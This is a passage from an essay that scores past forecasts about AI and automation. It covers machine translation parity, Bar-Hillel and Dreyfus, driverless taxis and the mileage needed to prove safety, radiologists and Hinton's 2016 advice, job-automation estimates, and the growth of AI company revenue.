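Microsoft announced the best-known milestone in machine translation in March 2018, seven months after it claimed parity in speech recognition for the second time. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system matched professional translators on a set of news stories and clearly beat non-professionals recruited online. The stories came from the 2017 evaluation run by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation.

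*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) re-examined that result and found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine's. Whether the machine seemed equal depended on who judged it and how much text they saw. A judge who sees one sentence at a time can't notice, for example, that a name changes halfway through an article. About half of the Chinese test sentences had themselves been translated from English, and such text tends to be simpler than original Chinese. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined three claims from WMT's 2019 evaluation and upheld only the claim that machines had reached parity from English into German.

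WMT has since made its tests harder. In 2025 it used only texts originally written in the source language, supplied them as whole documents, and picked difficult ones for news, speech and social media. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. At least for these languages and texts, this refutes Bar-Hillel's claim that machine quality would never approach that of qualified translators. It does not show that machines beat the best translators, since the comparison was with whichever human translation WMT had commissioned.

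Speech was the hardest material, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts, and literature was the easiest. Experts in the 1950s had expected the reverse. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature and was aiming at technical prose. However, the 2025 literary test was not very demanding. The English text was an amateur story from a fan fiction site, and the organisers had too little literary material to select the hardest passages.

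Technical prose is still difficult for machine translation. WMT (2026) describes general translation as nearly human for languages with plenty of data, but science, technology and legal texts as "far from saturation". Systems handle specialised terms almost perfectly within a sentence but much less well across a document. The 2025 general test provides little evidence about long documents, since its English news articles averaged only about 640 words.

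The evidence is also thinner for smaller languages. In 2025 WMT added 15 language pairs, including English into Kannada and Marathi, for which it used only automatic scores. On the main pairs, one system had the best automatic scores almost everywhere, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best system. The 2026 evaluation was due to include Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). These languages have few speakers and little electronic text, a serious handicap for systems that learn from examples.

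Researchers no longer need a separate method for each language, though. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that used the same procedure for all 23 translation directions. A language model produced a series of translations, trying to refine them as it went, then compared them in pairs to choose the best one.

### Bar-Hillel's argument in its parts

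Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world and that no program in 1960 had it. He wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down specifically for the program. Language models learn a great deal about boxes, pens and their sizes from text that people wrote for other purposes. Current models translate his example sentence correctly and can explain why, but this is weak evidence because the sentence is famous and their training data probably includes discussions of it. Good results on texts published only months before a test are better evidence.

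Weaver's proposal looks stronger now than it did in 1960. Modern systems determine a word's meaning from many words on either side, as he suggested. This works because they have already learned from billions of other words, so Bar-Hillel was correct that context is enough only for a reader with prior knowledge.

Inference has been less of an obstacle than Bar-Hillel expected. Like a person, a model does not need to store the fact that eight chairs are fewer than eleven. Models still make mistakes, but his conclusion that occasional failures make a human editor necessary conflicts with his own standard. In the main survey, he conceded that qualified translators also make mistakes and said he was comparing only averages. A machine that misreads a rare sentence can still equal, on average, a person who misreads different ones.

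His 1953 forecast has held up best. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had both the learning and the storage he called for. Its 175 billion adjustable numbers take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Dedicated translation models need far less storage, which suggests that learning was more important.

### Claims about methods and claims about machines

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus has a similarly mixed record. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he mocked the weak play of chess programs and argued that good players see which part of the board matters instead of searching through many moves. Two years later the program Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus said he had only described the programs of the time, a fair reply to people who quote him as saying computers would never play well. He may also have been right about how people play. But he had suggested that search could not replace a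 player's sense of the position, and Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second.

Dreyfus did much better on rule-based programs in general. He argued that people handle ambiguous situations through skills they cannot spell out, so programmers could not capture intelligence by writing rules. The systems that now translate and converse learned from examples instead. Armstrong and colleagues call his criticism very prescient, and note that by any reasonable measure available at the time, the Dartmouth organisers should have been more reliable forecasters than he was. They also think he could have improved the field if he had been less hostile to the people in it.

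Marcus, by contrast, dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI in mathematics as "pure fantasy" without naming a method that would fail or an obstacle to overcome. Todd dates Schmidt's forecast to July 2025. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 14 months later, so Marcus was wrong. Had he said that language models could not do it without some particular addition, readers could now check whether the successful systems had that addition.

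Some claims about what machines can't do have held up only because no evidence could count against them. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a mind can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that a machine, being a formal system, can never prove. Armstrong and colleagues note that this puts no limit on what a machine can do. At most, they can derive a prediction that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. A forecaster who accepted Lucas's argument would not know from it whether machines would translate novels or prove theorems.

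In these cases, claims that a particular method would fail have mostly held up, while claims about all machines have failed wherever anyone could test them. Bar-Hillel was right about programs that do not learn, and Dreyfus about hand-written rules. Fortner's evidence about speech recognition also supported only a claim about one kind of recogniser. But claims about methods are tested less severely, because researchers usually abandon a disappointing method and nobody finds out what it could have done with fifty more years of work and today's computers. The sample is also small and includes only famous cases.

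A claim that the present method will fail is also weak evidence about when another will succeed. Bar-Hillel named learning as a possible answer in 1953, and neural networks became the dominant method of machine translation more than sixty years later. In speech recognition, rapid progress with a new method began about a year after Fortner declared the field dead. A breakthrough can therefore come very soon or take a very long time, and anyone who reads "not without a breakthrough" as "not for decades" is adding a forecast of their own.

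Bar-Hillel's forecast that machines would never produce fully automatic, human-quality translation held up until at least the 2010s, whereas Dostert's 1954 forecast that machine translation would arrive soon was too optimistic for half a century. Bar-Hillel's mistake hardly mattered to an agency deciding what to fund in 1960, because "never" and "not for fifty years" led to the same decision. He advised such agencies to build systems in which machines helped human translators, which was good advice for decades.

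The reason given for saying machines will never do something is a better guide to whether they will than the speaker's confidence. Armstrong and colleagues give the conservation of energy as an impossibility claim that works, since it rules out perpetual motion machines of any design. Bar-Hillel's reason applied only to machines that rely on facts that people write down. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had a similar kind of program in mind in 2004, when they used driving in traffic as an example of work that would be very hard to automate.

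## Self-driving cars and the gap between demonstration and service

When Levy and Murnane chose driving in traffic as their example of a task that is hard to automate in 2004, cars had already steered themselves for thousands of miles on public roads. Yet the public could not hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, when Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix. Forecasters who saw a car drive itself and expected a service within a few years were usually wrong, mainly because a service has to be far more reliable than a demonstration.

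### Demonstrations on chosen roads

In 1987 the engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich got a van to drive itself by camera along an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 km/h. In 1995 they took a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark and back through ordinary traffic, at times faster than 175 km/h. The computers did about 95% of the driving, and the car once went 158 km without human help, but on average a person stepped in about every nine kilometres.

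That summer Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The two men worked the accelerator and brakes throughout and steered for the other 51 miles. Both teams drove mostly on motorways, which have no pedestrians, traffic lights or turns across oncoming traffic.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, then held contests with nobody in the vehicles. In the first, in March 2004, no entrant got much further than seven miles on the 142-mile desert course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a former air base, where six vehicles completed about 60 miles in traffic with one another and with human-driven cars.

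A plot of these results would show very fast progress, but DARPA changed the task each time and kept pedestrians and cyclists off the streets in 2007. The organisers decided what the machines would have to handle, as did the linguists who picked the sentences for the Georgetown-IBM translation demonstration. A taxi company can't control what happens on the streets it chooses to serve.

### Levy and Murnane's left turn

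In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane described a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver sees moving cars, signals, shopfronts and perhaps a police officer, and has to judge which of them matter. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing rules that would let a computer do the same, though they gave no date with this forecast.

In 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional human control. Writers began, prematurely, to cite Levy and Murnane's forecast as one proved wrong within six years. Google's cars still needed a person ready to take the wheel, so the company had not automated the driver's job.

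By 2026 the left turn was no longer a good example of a task that computers cannot do. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and estimates that average human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. Levy and Murnane were therefore wrong if they meant that computers could not make the turn. They were closer to right that written rules would not be enough, because current cars learn from examples to recognise objects and predict how they will move.

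### What "self-driving" can mean

A forecast about self-driving cars may refer to any of three achievements. The first is supervised driving, in which the car steers and brakes while a person watches and remains responsible. The second is a driverless service, which carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only within an area the company has mapped and approved. The third is a driverless car that its owner could send anywhere a human could drive.

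Brooks recalls that in 2018 most people took "self-driving car" to mean a family car that nobody needed to drive. Now they mostly mean driverless taxis. A forecaster can therefore seem to have been right because the phrase has come to mean something easier to achieve.

The best-known forecasts of the 2010s mix all three:

| Forecaster and year | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Selected riders, with a safety driver, in 2017; driverless rides for the public in 2020 |
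| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | Nissan has several self-driving models ready for the market | 2020 | Missed; Nissan sold driver assistance |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Ford has cars without a steering wheel or pedals in a taxi service | 2021 | Missed; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Unmet |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Unmet |
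| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors, 2017 | Its Cruise division runs driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides began in 2022; the company disbanded Cruise in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis on the road | 2020 | Unmet; about 1,300 in December 2026 |

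Famous failures are easy to find, so the table can't give a success rate. Neither can Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, which lists 44 failed forecasts about AI and automation, six of them by Musk. In a shorter version with one forecast per person, including Ghosn and Fields, Keenable calls self-driving vehicles the densest group of recent failures.

Brin and General Motors forecast a limited service, and on a strict reading each was about three years too early, although General Motors never reached the scale it promised. On a loose reading Brin was on time, since some members of the public rode in Waymo's cars in 2017. The forecasts that remain unmet years later concern scale or ordinary car ownership. Musk's coast-to-coast drive would only have been another demonstration, and the Carnegie Mellon minivan had steered itself for all but 51 miles of a cross-country trip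 22 years earlier.

### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo has become a large business by the standards of 2020. It operated in 15 US cities in October and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Figures from California's regulator show 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% in a year (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

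The number of cities Waymo serves exaggerates its coverage. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars across 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, but only dozens of cars across 155 square kilometres in Denver. Waymo expands by adding pieces of territory. In October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported one such expansion, spread across five areas. Waymo had about 4,000 cars that month and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

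Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an employee in each. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without employees on board (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but did not make clear whether this includes miles with staff in the car (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). An outside tracker puts the fleet at more than 1,300 cars, some of them two-seat Cybercabs with no steering wheel or pedals. That is about 0.13% of the million that Musk expected in 2020.

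Cars that can drive themselves anywhere do not yet exist. Tesla said in October that it might deliver Cybercabs to private customers by the end of the year, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the buyers would not be able to use them.

### Why 99% is far from finished

Suppose a self-driving car has a 1% chance of failing in each mile. It will complete a ten-mile demonstration without failing about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), so a journalist who rides along will probably see a car that seems able to drive itself.

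American drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. If every failure killed someone, the car would have to become about 920,000 times more reliable to match them. Most failures are harmless, so suppose instead that one in a thousand would be fatal. The car could then fail once in 92,000 miles, which still means becoming 920 times more reliable. The time this takes depends on how quickly the developers reduce failures:

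Years needed = h × log₂(current failure rate / acceptable failure rate)

Here h is the number of years it takes to halve the failure rate. If h is one year, a 920-fold improvement takes about ten years and a 920,000-fold improvement about twenty. If h is two years, they take about twenty and forty. The rates are invented, but they illustrate how a car could have crossed a continent in 1995 and still been decades away from carrying passengers without a driver. A successful demonstration shows only that the failure rate is low enough to complete one trip.

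Success rates can make the gap between a demonstration and a service look smaller than it is. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine tenths of the failures and may take as much work as the previous tenfold reduction. As with Todd's benchmark scores, ratios are a better guide than differences in percentage points, but near the top of the scale the ratios need to compare failure rates.

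### How many miles would prove it

A developer also has to know that the car has become safe enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far cars would have to drive to show this. If F is the chance of a failure in one mile, reliability is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without a failure is R^n. A run without failures then supports a claim of reliability R with confidence

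C = 1 − R^n

so the number of miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the human death rate, F is 0.0000000109 per mile. At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3.0, and the denominator is almost exactly −F, so the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

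Measuring the death rate takes much longer. To estimate it to within 20%, with 95% confidence, testers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 400 years. Safer cars would need an even longer test because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

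In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one critic objected that every car developer takes many precautions, and so has reasons for confidence before the first test mile. On this view, it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to that confidence. This is a fair description of how engineers reason, but outsiders who can't inspect the precautions have to rely more on the test miles.

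In practice, the service began first, and the miles came from operating it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. At the average American death rate, human driving over that distance would have led to about three deaths, which is too few for a useful comparison.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they allow a clearer comparison with human drivers. Over those miles, Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, and the company estimates that human drivers on similar streets would have had about 58. If that estimate is right, the true rate is probably at least 85% below the human one, even allowing for chance in such a small count. It takes billions of miles to measure a death rate precisely, but far fewer to detect a very large difference in serious crashes.

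Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it lets other researchers download the data. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, and the human estimate leaves out freeways. An independent study of an earlier period found a smaller advantage. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but in Austin its rate was higher than human drivers' rate.

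Tesla has published much weaker evidence. In July 2026 it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). American drivers average 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have about 0.7 over that distance and a 49% chance of none. Even if "notable" includes every crash that would be reported, Tesla's record is weak evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers.

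### Rare situations, regulators and money

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that this was safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, a backlog of requests built up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo had added the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the step had worked in smaller power cuts.

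The reliability calculation assumes that failures happen independently, but a power cut or an earthquake can cause the same problem for every car in a city at once. Testing on ordinary days provides little evidence about how the cars would cope, and a larger fleet makes the problem worse. Brooks also describes an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery lorry outside his house while a heavy load hung off the lorry's back. He had to stand in the car's way. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

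A single serious failure can also shut down a service. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about it. General Motors suspended the service that year. Rules also differ between states. Waymo needed approval from California's regulator to expand into Sacramento and San Diego, while most of Tesla's taxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. Forecasters could not have predicted the timing of such decisions from any measurement of a car's driving ability.

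A taxi service still has operating costs after it removes the driver. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In California, its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million, though the division has other businesses and Waymo is spending heavily to expand. A driverless taxi service can therefore work well for years before anyone knows whether it can be profitable.

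### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks made his predictions about driving in January 2018, when many company leaders expected driverless cars within three years. Their position in late 2026 is as follows:

| Prediction | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Held, narrowly; Waymo's 2020 service was suburban |
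| Similar taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive | Not before 2025 | Held |
| Similar taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Open; Waymo is in 15 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | About eight years too late, judged by what riders get |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | Open |
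| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York | Not before 2035 | Open |

The prediction about 50 cities will probably hold, since Waymo lists only 15 more American cities as coming next. The one about banning human drivers is the riskiest because it has both an earliest and a latest date.

Brooks's worst miss is his prediction for 2032. In his 2025 review, he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, but he did not mark himself wrong, because people in a control centre help the cars. He applies the same test to executives. In 2017 he collected 20 of their forecasts. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled, even late.

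His objection is reasonable if the forecast was about technology that needs no people. He wrote that cars were believed to need remote help "every few miles". According to California's figures for the third quarter of 2026, cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or once every 206 miles. The figures may leave out brief consultations while a car keeps moving, and the cars may have improved since he wrote. Even so, a taxi that stops for advice every 206 miles is much closer to what Brooks expected for 2032 than to the supervised cars of 2018.

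Events have also quickly undercut scepticism about Tesla. In January 2026 Brooks thought the company was "years away from any realistic deployment" of taxis without a steering wheel. Eleven months later, Cybercabs were operating in Austin and Dallas. The service is small, so he could still argue that it isn't a "realistic deployment". But he had judged how far away the next step was from Tesla's long record of missed dates, and the history of speech recognition shows how unreliable that method is.

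### Which tasks allow another try

Driving is unusually unforgiving because the car must act at once, a bad mistake can kill, and nobody can take it back. Mathematical proof is almost the opposite. If a system has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, 459 independent attempts give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. A program such as Lean can reject the failures, which use up only computing time. OpenAI could therefore run thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and publish only what worked. A success rate far too low for a taxi can be enough to settle a famous conjecture, although real attempts by the same model are not fully independent, and some problems may be beyond it however often it tries.

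This helps to explain why AI went from solving test problems to producing new mathematics so much faster than self-driving cars went from successful test drives to taxi service. Drafting text and writing code that automatic tests can check are also easy to retry after a failure. Pilotless passenger flights, surgery and care robots in people's homes are more like driving, so forecasters should expect a longer wait between a good demonstration and regular service.

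Office work falls in between. An AI agent can redo a report, but the same job may also involve sending payments or confidential emails, which it can't take back. METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success are useful for work that someone will check, but work that has to be right the first time needs a higher success rate. Extending the curve from GPT-5's two published horizons to 99% success gives tasks of about half a minute, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. The curve is unreliable that far out, and newer models do better, but the required success rate can move a forecast by years.

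Developers can sometimes change a task so that failures are less serious. When a Waymo car is unsure, it can often stop and ask a person, which turns a possible crash into a delay. Stopping safely is harder on a freeway, which may be partly why Waymo began service on city streets. Dickmanns and the Carnegie Mellon team had found freeways the easiest place to start, so a forecaster who looked only at how well the cars drove would have expected freeway service first.

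## Forecasts of use, revenue and jobs

Robotaxis took years to go from driving well to running as a regular service. The gap is wider in radiology, where software has become good at reading many kinds of scan but hospitals still hire people to read them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it "might be ten years".

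The economist Joshua Gans was in the room and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic work, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on hospitals, insurers and patients. That advice implied a forecast too, because it made sense only if hospitals would need few new radiologists by 2021 or 2022. An American radiology residency takes five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have finished in one of those years.

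### Reading images

Hinton soon turned out to be right on narrow questions. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them for radiology. Knowable Magazine (2026) concludes that AI matches or exceeds doctors at interpreting some images.

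Most of these models check for one condition in one type of scan, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Their accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. One radiologist described a model that flags surgical staples as bleeding.

Good test results had misled people before. In 1998, the FDA approved an earlier kind of software for reading mammograms, after trials in which it helped doctors find cancer. By 2010, American clinics were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

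Current software has done much better in a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Radiologists still took part, so the trial provides strong evidence for AI as an aid but little evidence about AI working alone.

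AI has done worse on broader questions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that three radiologists beat every system they were compared with on a balanced set of chest X-ray questions. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), AI models' average accuracy score was 0.65 in radiology, the lowest of eight specialties, and 0.95 in neurology. This may be changing. In September, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *Hinton错了！* ("Hinton was wrong!", 2026) that *Science* had published what it called the first general imaging AI to reach expert level.

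Hinton forecast that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. AI was better at finding a named condition on a standard scan well before the five years were up. After five years it was not yet better at reading whatever scan came in, and after ten the evidence is still mixed.

### Radiologists' jobs

The forecast about radiologists' jobs clearly failed. AI Forecast Ledger cites a count showing that the number of US radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. An economist quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the growth over ten years at about 10%. Employers had 7,469 open radiology job postings in May 2026, and residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology jobs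 will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Works in Progress reports a 48% rise over a decade, but consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real gain was closer to 10%.

Some of the evidence used against Hinton is not relevant to what he predicted. AI Forecast Ledger quotes his forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists, but marks it "missed" because AI had not displaced them by 2021, which concerns only jobs. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts the forecast with a shortage of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists take the scans and do not interpret them.

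Some obstacles would have remained even with better software. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself, because one faulty program could harm many patients.

A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut all of that reading by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, it would free about 16% of the working day (0.36 × 0.44). But radiologists' caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If their other work grew at the same rate, hospitals would need about 5% more radiologists than before (1.25 × 0.84 = 1.05).

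A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the remaining 64% includes meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, and that a typical radiologist probably spends most of the day on images. If images take up 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.92, a fall of 8%. The 44% saving is also too high for clinics that never used two readers. So even the direction of the effect depends on how radiologists spend their time, which the software's accuracy does not measure.

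Reading scans faster can create more work. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists did 98% more CT work within a year. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, as doctors ordered scans they would once have thought too slow to be useful.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he thinks he was too hasty but right about the direction. This is a reasonable defence of his prediction, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists.

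Gans sees radiologists as a hopeful example for other workers, because they seemed to be in clear danger and have done well. I think that goes too far, because licensing and liability rules protect few other occupations as much. Content moderators have much less of this protection, and machines now make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

### The 47% estimate and the case of translators

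In the best-known forecast about jobs in general, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine learning researchers first judged by hand whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine measures of the skills a job needs, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and they counted anything above 70% as high risk.

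Frey and Osborne wrote that nearly half of all jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not trying to estimate how many of those jobs employers would actually automate. Many people took this to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The US economy has added more than 20 million jobs since 2013, which refutes that reading but not the estimate itself. Nobody can score the estimate properly because it has no firm date and no test for when an occupation has become automatable.

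Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to check, and parts of it look wrong. They gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% probability of being automatable. They gave writers and authors about 4%, because they expected originality to be a lasting obstacle to automation. By 2026, people were using AI to draft text far more widely than to drive trucks.

They put interpreters and translators in the middle, at 38%. Unlike a hospital, a client who wants a translation can often use a machine without asking a regulator or an insurer. Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, in *Lost in Translation* (2025), compared American local labour markets and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that about 28,000 more translation jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of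 translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, but the effect on translators looks real, and headcounts alone would understate it.

### Revenue grew faster than forecast

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

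The median forecast was too low partly because its starting point was outdated. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but its number for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts total revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. That correction removes roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, while many respondents had assumed a factor of two or three.

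Later forecasts were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By contrast, Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

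Use at work also grew a little faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

The survey respondents overestimated public concern, although they had underestimated revenue. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%, but only 0.625% did. Some of those who gave the highest forecasts had expected job losses to alarm people. The question also doesn't capture all concern about AI, because someone can worry a good deal about it and still name the cost of living as the most important problem.

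They did no better on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

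### Little visible effect on the whole economy

AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. This is compatible with the surge in revenue. The US economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so revenue of $100 billion would be about 0.3% of that, even if Americans had paid all of it.

Two studies from 2025 examined AI's effect on employment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll data. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed,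 while older workers' employment held up. Both findings can be true, since a small average effect can hide a large change for one group. Both studies used data from before the strongest current models.

Forecasting little change in a large economy over a few years takes no great skill, since the "no change" rule that did well in the 2022 tournament would have given the same answer. A few years of little change also can't confirm the view in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI will take decades to spread. Bolder forecasts can't be judged yet, such as Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

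### One author, one method, two kinds of claim

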